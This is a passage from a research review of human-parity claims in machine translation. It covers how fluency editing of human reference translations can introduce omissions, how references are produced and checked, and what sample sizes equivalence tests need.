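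Even a separate accuracy score may miss the damage that a fluency edit does. In the Russian data, segments with more mistranslations had clearly lower accuracy scores (Kendall's tau of −0.62), but omissions had almost no relation to accuracy (−0.02). Omissions were uncommon (0.17 per segment), but overly vague translations were also uncommon (0.14) and still correlated with lower accuracy (−0.21). The linguists marked both kinds of error as equally severe. Perhaps omissions occurred mostly in translations that were otherwise good, or perhaps raters gave them too little thought when setting the final score. Either way, an evaluator looking for signs of a fluency edit should count omissions as well as score accuracy.

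### Had anyone edited these references for fluency?

Neither study shows that an editor had polished its human reference. Both found the pattern that a fluency edit would produce, but a translator who translates freely or in a hurry could also produce it.

More is known about the Czech reference. According to WMT's description, quoted by Popel and colleagues, the agency kept each sentence separate and aimed to translate literally where possible. A second translator read a representative part of the work, but only to score the first translator. The agency confirmed that it had switched off machine translation. The description includes no revision or fluency edit, and a heavy edit is unlikely because the agency was aiming for literal translation.

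The errors also suggest that nobody edited the Czech human translation heavily. It had significantly more grammar and spelling errors than the machine translation, and a native editor working on style should have caught many of them. In the 2020 experiment, by contrast, H_B was missing fewer grammatical words than either of the other translations.

Kocmi and colleagues checked the WMT references with an automatic metric based on GPT-4, and Russian was one of the two target languages with the worst scores. The Russian agency improved its first draft after they showed it the scores. They do not say what the agency changed, so the revision may have corrected mistakes in meaning, smoothed the style or done both. Popov and colleagues give the types of error only for all eight translations together, so it is unclear whether the human reference lost its accuracy points through omissions or mistranslations.

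### Parity for news, contracts and novels

When a machine translation is more accurate and a human one more fluent, calling them equal hides a trade-off that may matter to the reader. A more useful definition of parity would require the machine to score no more than a set margin below the human translation on accuracy, and separately on fluency. The margins should depend on what the text is for. Dubformer scored 2.8 points above the human reference on accuracy and 3.0 below it on fluency. Ignoring sampling error, it would reach parity with a fluency margin of five points but not with a margin of two.

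Popel and colleagues argue that readers of factual news may gain more from better-preserved meaning than they lose from slightly worse style. That seems right for a report on an election or a company's results. But newsrooms often want more than a faithful translation. *Process visualization feedback in news translation* describes how news translators reorganise, condense and rewrite their sources, a practice known as transediting. If an editor has asked for a shorter article, leaving out a minor detail is part of the job. Raters can mark it as an error only if the translator was told to keep everything, as the translators of WMT's 2019 references were.

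Legal texts call for a much stricter margin on accuracy. Dropping "written" from the invented clause "The tenant may sublet the flat only with the landlord's written consent" makes it read a little more smoothly but lets the tenant rely on spoken consent. No gain in fluency makes up for that, so averaging the accuracy and fluency scores makes little sense for legal texts. Parity should mean that the machine makes serious errors of meaning no more often than a competent legal translator, with fluency considered only after that. Neither study included contracts or statutes. Kocmi and colleagues summarise a test of 16 English–Hindi systems, all of which struggled with the archaic style of legal writing, but those systems date from 2024.

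Both teams suggest that fluency may deserve priority in literary translation. But fluency in their sense differs from literary quality. RATE gives its top fluency marks to a translation that reads like original Russian with perfect grammar, while a novelist may have written a narrator who rambles or speaks in fragments. A translator who tidied up that voice could gain points for fluency and spoil the book. Assessing parity for a novel would require a separate judgement of style, preferably by people who translate literature. The Russian sample offers little evidence on this, because it contains only 63 literary segments, all from stories on the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own, and the published scores combine them with the news, speech and social media posts.

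## How should references be made, checked and described?

Läubli and colleagues advise against heavy fluency editing, though they did not list this advice among the recommendations that WMT adopted in 2019. Evaluators who follow the advice must still decide who or what writes the first version, who may change it and how to check the result.

### From scratch or from machine output

WMT has since changed how it makes references. In 2024, according to Freitag and colleagues, translators had to work "from scratch", without post-editing machine output. For 2026, WMT gave translators a new brief and encouraged post-editing (WMT, 2026).

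Translating references from scratch has better support when the aim is to test for parity. When Graham and colleagues re-evaluated Microsoft's system, it scored significantly below H_A, the translation from scratch, but about the same as a human correction of Google's output (76.5 against 76.6). They did not accept this tie as evidence of human parity, because the second reference was corrected machine output.

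Post-editing a current system's output may give better results. In the 2026 ratings that Kanojia and colleagues analysed, post-edited references had fewer errors per segment than references translated from scratch (0.81 against 1.22), but slightly more major errors (0.36 against 0.30). The two kinds of reference mostly cover different language pairs, so these figures don't show which method is better.

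The quality of a machine translation is a poor predictor of its quality after correction. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), DeepL produced the best raw translations of specialised texts, but Systran's output scored higher than DeepL's after correction (89.7 against 84.5). Corrections by specialists in natural language processing were also rated higher than those by translators. An evaluator who allows post-editing therefore needs ratings of the finished reference as well as any ratings of the machine's draft.

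A reference made without human translators may be enough for ranking machines. Kanojia and colleagues ranked 30 systems with chrF, once against their machine-made references and once against human translations from scratch. The two rankings agreed about equally well with human ratings (Kendall's tau of 0.83 and 0.82). But GPT-5.5, which had supplied 23 percent of the machine-made references, had the highest chrF score against them over the whole test set and only the eighth-highest human rating. Evaluators should leave any system that helped to write the reference out of the ranking, or at least flag its score.

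### A last check against the source

If an editor polishes a reference, someone should compare it with the source afterwards. The experiments on revision and on language-model editing strongly support giving editors the source, but the evidence on the order of the steps is weaker. Robert's revisers corrected somewhat fewer accuracy errors when they compared the draft with the source last, but those errors were already in the draft. A final check is meant to catch errors that the editor adds, which Robert did not count.

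The check is quicker if the evaluator has kept the unedited version. A program that compares the two texts will highlight every deletion, and the checker can look up each one in the source. In the invented sentence about the closed bridge, the program would have highlighted "for the time being".

Kim and colleagues found that people easily notice damage to a reference when they can compare it with a clean version. Native speakers shown a source text with a clean reference and a deliberately corrupted one preferred the clean one 99.8 percent of the time. Many of the corruptions garbled or replaced much of the text, so a small omission, such as a missing "recently", would be harder to spot. Checkers should also verify names. In the three WMT test sets where raters recorded name errors separately, name errors made up 3 to 15 percent of the errors in the references.

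The editor's instructions also affect how much of the content is preserved. Kanojia and colleagues had GPT-5.5 edit machine translations with three different prompts. With two of them, the team's measure of preserved content fell from 0.863 to 0.839 and 0.834. With the third, which told the model to leave correct passages exactly as they were and change only confirmed mistakes, it rose to 0.911. This prompt also had stricter rules about the target language, which may explain part of the gain. Even with this prompt, the model rewrote more than 98 percent of the documents, so telling an editor to leave correct passages alone doesn't guarantee few changes.

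### Keeping the version before editing

WMT24++, a benchmark that Deutsch and colleagues released in 2025, includes both professional translations and versions corrected by human editors. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) describes it as covering 54 target languages and regional varieties, with 960 English segments of news, literature, social media and speech from WMT's 2024 test set. The editors left alone what they found acceptable. They changed 42.8 percent of segments on average, although the paper gives 52.2 percent elsewhere.

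Marmonier and colleagues measured how closely each version followed the wording and structure of the English. Of the human edits, 44.2 percent made the translation freer, 29.1 percent made it more literal, and the rest hardly changed how literal it was. A heavy fluency edit should move most sentences away from the source, so this does not look like one. The measure cannot show whether accuracy rose or fell. That would require blind ratings of both versions.

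The team also had six language models edit the same first versions with the source available. It prompted them only to improve quality, but they changed 87 to 99 percent of the segments. An agency that runs a finished human translation through a language model may therefore get back a text with changes in almost every segment, and an evaluator without the earlier version could not easily notice.

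### Blind ratings against the right source

Evaluators can check a reference by having people rate it as if it were another machine translation. *Assessing Human-Parity in Machine Translation on the Segment Level* (Graham, Federmann and colleagues, 2020) reports such a check for three language pairs from WMT's 2019 evaluation. Bilingual raters saw the source and one translation, without knowing whether a person or Facebook's system had produced it. For each language pair, the team used 540 segments and collected at least 15 ratings of each translation.

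For English to Russian, where WMT had found parity, the machine scored below 50 on 12 segments where the human translation scored above 50. The reverse never happened. In one case, the machine translated "detained" migrant children as "delayed". The average scores had hidden these failures. Fifteen ratings per translation are worth the cost only if the evaluator wants to judge individual segments. For comparing averages, the same money is better spent on more segments.

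Raters must also judge a translation against the text the translator worked from. Freitag and colleagues report that in WMT's 2024 evaluation, raters of English–German and English–Spanish compared translations of speech with an automatic transcript, while the human translators had worked from an error-free version. A correct human translation could therefore look wrong. The next table shows where the references rank with and without speech, using the published averages weighted by number of segments.

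| Reference | Rank, all texts | Rank, without speech |
|---|---|---|
| English–German, reference A | 9 of 19 | 7 of 19 |
| English–German, reference B | 6 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| English–Spanish | 8 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

When speech is excluded, only three machines beat the Spanish reference, down from seven, and only one beats both German references, down from five. The 2024 results are therefore weaker evidence that machines had overtaken human translators than the full rankings suggest. People may also translate speech less well than other texts. But for Japanese to Chinese, where raters did have the corrected transcript, the human reference had the second-best score on speech.

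### More than one reference

With only one reference, an evaluator can't easily tell a strong machine from a weak translator. For automatic metrics, Zouhar and Bojar found that averaging over at least three references brought most of the benefit, and that references from cheap and expensive agencies could be mixed. They also cite earlier work on BLEU in which six or seven references for 100 to 200 sentences were about as useful as a single reference for 3,000.

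When testing for parity, evaluators should compare the machine with each human translation separately and publish every result. Toral's German–English case is the best argument for this, because the two comparisons led to different conclusions, and averaging the human translations would have hidden the difference.

### What to record about a reference

WMT (2026) labels each reference in its evaluation task "human", "postedit" (machine output corrected by a person) or "pseudo" (generated by a program). No label shows whether a human translation was edited for fluency, so H_A and H_B would both be "human".

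A more useful record would list each step. Here is what one for H_B would contain, based on what Läubli and colleagues published:

| Item | Entry for H_B |
|---|---|
| First version | Human translation from an agency |
| Later changes | "Native English check", which the authors also call aggressive editing |
| Source open during the edit | Not stated |
| Comparison with the source after the edit | Not stated |
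| Ratings of the version before the edit | None reported |
| Blind ratings of the final version | Accuracy and fluency, against H_A and a machine translation |

No experiment has tested whether such records improve evaluations, but they take very little effort to keep. The three missing entries are the main reason nobody can tell how many of H_B's omissions the editor caused.

### How many ratings does a parity claim need?

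Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference. It rises with the size of the difference and the number of texts, and falls as scores become more variable. Researchers often aim for 80 percent. The table shows power values from the 2019 paper by Graham and colleagues for three differences and three sample sizes. The first column gives the chance that the better translation receives the lower score, so 0.50 would mean no difference.

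| Chance that the better translation scores lower | 55 texts | 385 texts | 1,485 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 19% | 82% | over 99% |
| 0.47 | 8% | 30% | 81% |
| 0.49 | 6% | 8% | 16% |

Graham and colleagues planned their study around a minimum of about 385 distinct translations. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many. Wei and colleagues found that notably increasing power over Microsoft's usual evaluations would take at least two to three times as many ratings. They recommend scheduling a few significance tests during data collection and stopping early if the result is clear, which could save 18 percent of the ratings without losing power. Evaluators have to plan these tests in advance, because repeated unplanned testing produces false positives.

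Evaluators who use an equivalence test to support a claim of parity must first choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. The test assumes that the real difference is at least that large, and evaluators can claim parity only if the ratings provide enough evidence to reject this assumption.

Suppose raters score 600 segments of a human translation and 600 of a machine translation. The human translation averages 85 and the machine translation 84. Wei and colleagues report standard deviations of 26 to 29 points for single ratings. With 26, and treating all ratings as independent, the standard error of the difference is:

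26 × √(2/600) ≈ 1.5 points

The one-point difference is not significant (p ≈ 0.5), so the machine has reached parity by the definition Hassan and colleagues used. If the evaluator had set a margin of 2 points, the machine would pass an equivalence test at the usual 5 percent level if the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lay entirely between −2 and +2. The interval is −1 ± 1.645 × 1.5, or about −3.5 to +1.5. The machine could be three points worse, so the evaluator has not shown equivalence.

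The number of segments needed depends heavily on the margin. This table gives the approximate number per translation for an 80 percent chance of passing, under the same assumptions:

| Margin | If the two are truly equal | If the machine is truly 1 point worse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2,900 | 8,400 |
| 3 points | 1,300 | 2,100 |
| 5 points | 460 | 550 |

Rating both translations of the same segments can reduce the number of segments needed. If the two scores for a segment have a correlation of 0.3, the evaluator needs 30 percent fewer segments. Using many segments from the same article increases the number needed, because their scores are not independent.

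Small samples make an equivalence test harder to pass, as the 2020 result for H_B shows. Raters preferred H_B to the machine in 54.9 percent of 182 untied comparisons of whole articles, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 49 to 61 percent. If the evaluator had defined equivalence as a preference between 45 and 55 percent, the result would have failed. Even if raters had no preference, the evaluator would need about 860 independent comparisons for an 80 percent chance of passing.

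Evaluators should choose the margin before they see any ratings, or they could widen it until the machine passes. A margin based on the difference between two professional translations can be far too generous if one of them is bad. A limit on serious mistakes, such as no more than one extra major accuracy error per hundred segments, is easier to explain to readers.

### An experiment on editing itself

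Liu and colleagues rated human translations before and after editing, but their editors were correcting errors, not polishing the style. To test the 2020 warning directly, researchers could start from one human draft of each text and compare three versions:

| Version | Source available to the editor | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | – | No editing |
| Polished | No | Make the text read well and keep the meaning |
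| Revised | Yes | The same, but check every sentence against the source |

The texts should be whole articles originally written in the source language, with draft translations from at least two agencies. About a dozen editors would each polish some articles and revise others, so that differences in skill affect the polished and revised versions equally. No editor should work on the same article twice, unlike in the experiment by Brunette and colleagues, where the revisers did.

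Professional translators would then rate the versions against the source without knowing where they came from. Each rater would see one human version of an article beside two machine translations, which fits the format WMT adopted in 2026 of showing three translations at a time. Raters would score accuracy and fluency separately and mark every omission. No rater should see two versions of the same draft, because the shared wording would reveal which translations were human.

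Every version is compared with the same machine translations. If raters score those consistently, any change in the gap between human and machine comes from the human version. Assuming independent ratings and a standard deviation of 26, the study would need about 870 segments per version to have 80 percent power to detect a loss of 3.5 points, the effect of paraphrasing on WMT's German reference. Detecting a loss of 2 points would take about 2,650. The researchers should include at least one machine system that scores slightly below the draft in a pilot, because a small loss of accuracy can change the conclusion only if the gap is already narrow.

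If the polished version loses accuracy and the revised one does not, the likely cause is that the polisher could not see the source. If both lose accuracy, polishing is risky even when the editor can see the source. If neither does, the omissions in H_B more probably came from its translator. The researchers should also apply the same equivalence margin to every comparison with a machine, to see whether any loss is large enough to produce a false claim of parity.

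Researchers could start more cheaply with WMT24++, whose editors changed about 410 segments per language on average. Having both versions of those segments rated blind would show whether ordinary editing makes human translations more or less accurate, but not how much the effect depends on editors having the source text.
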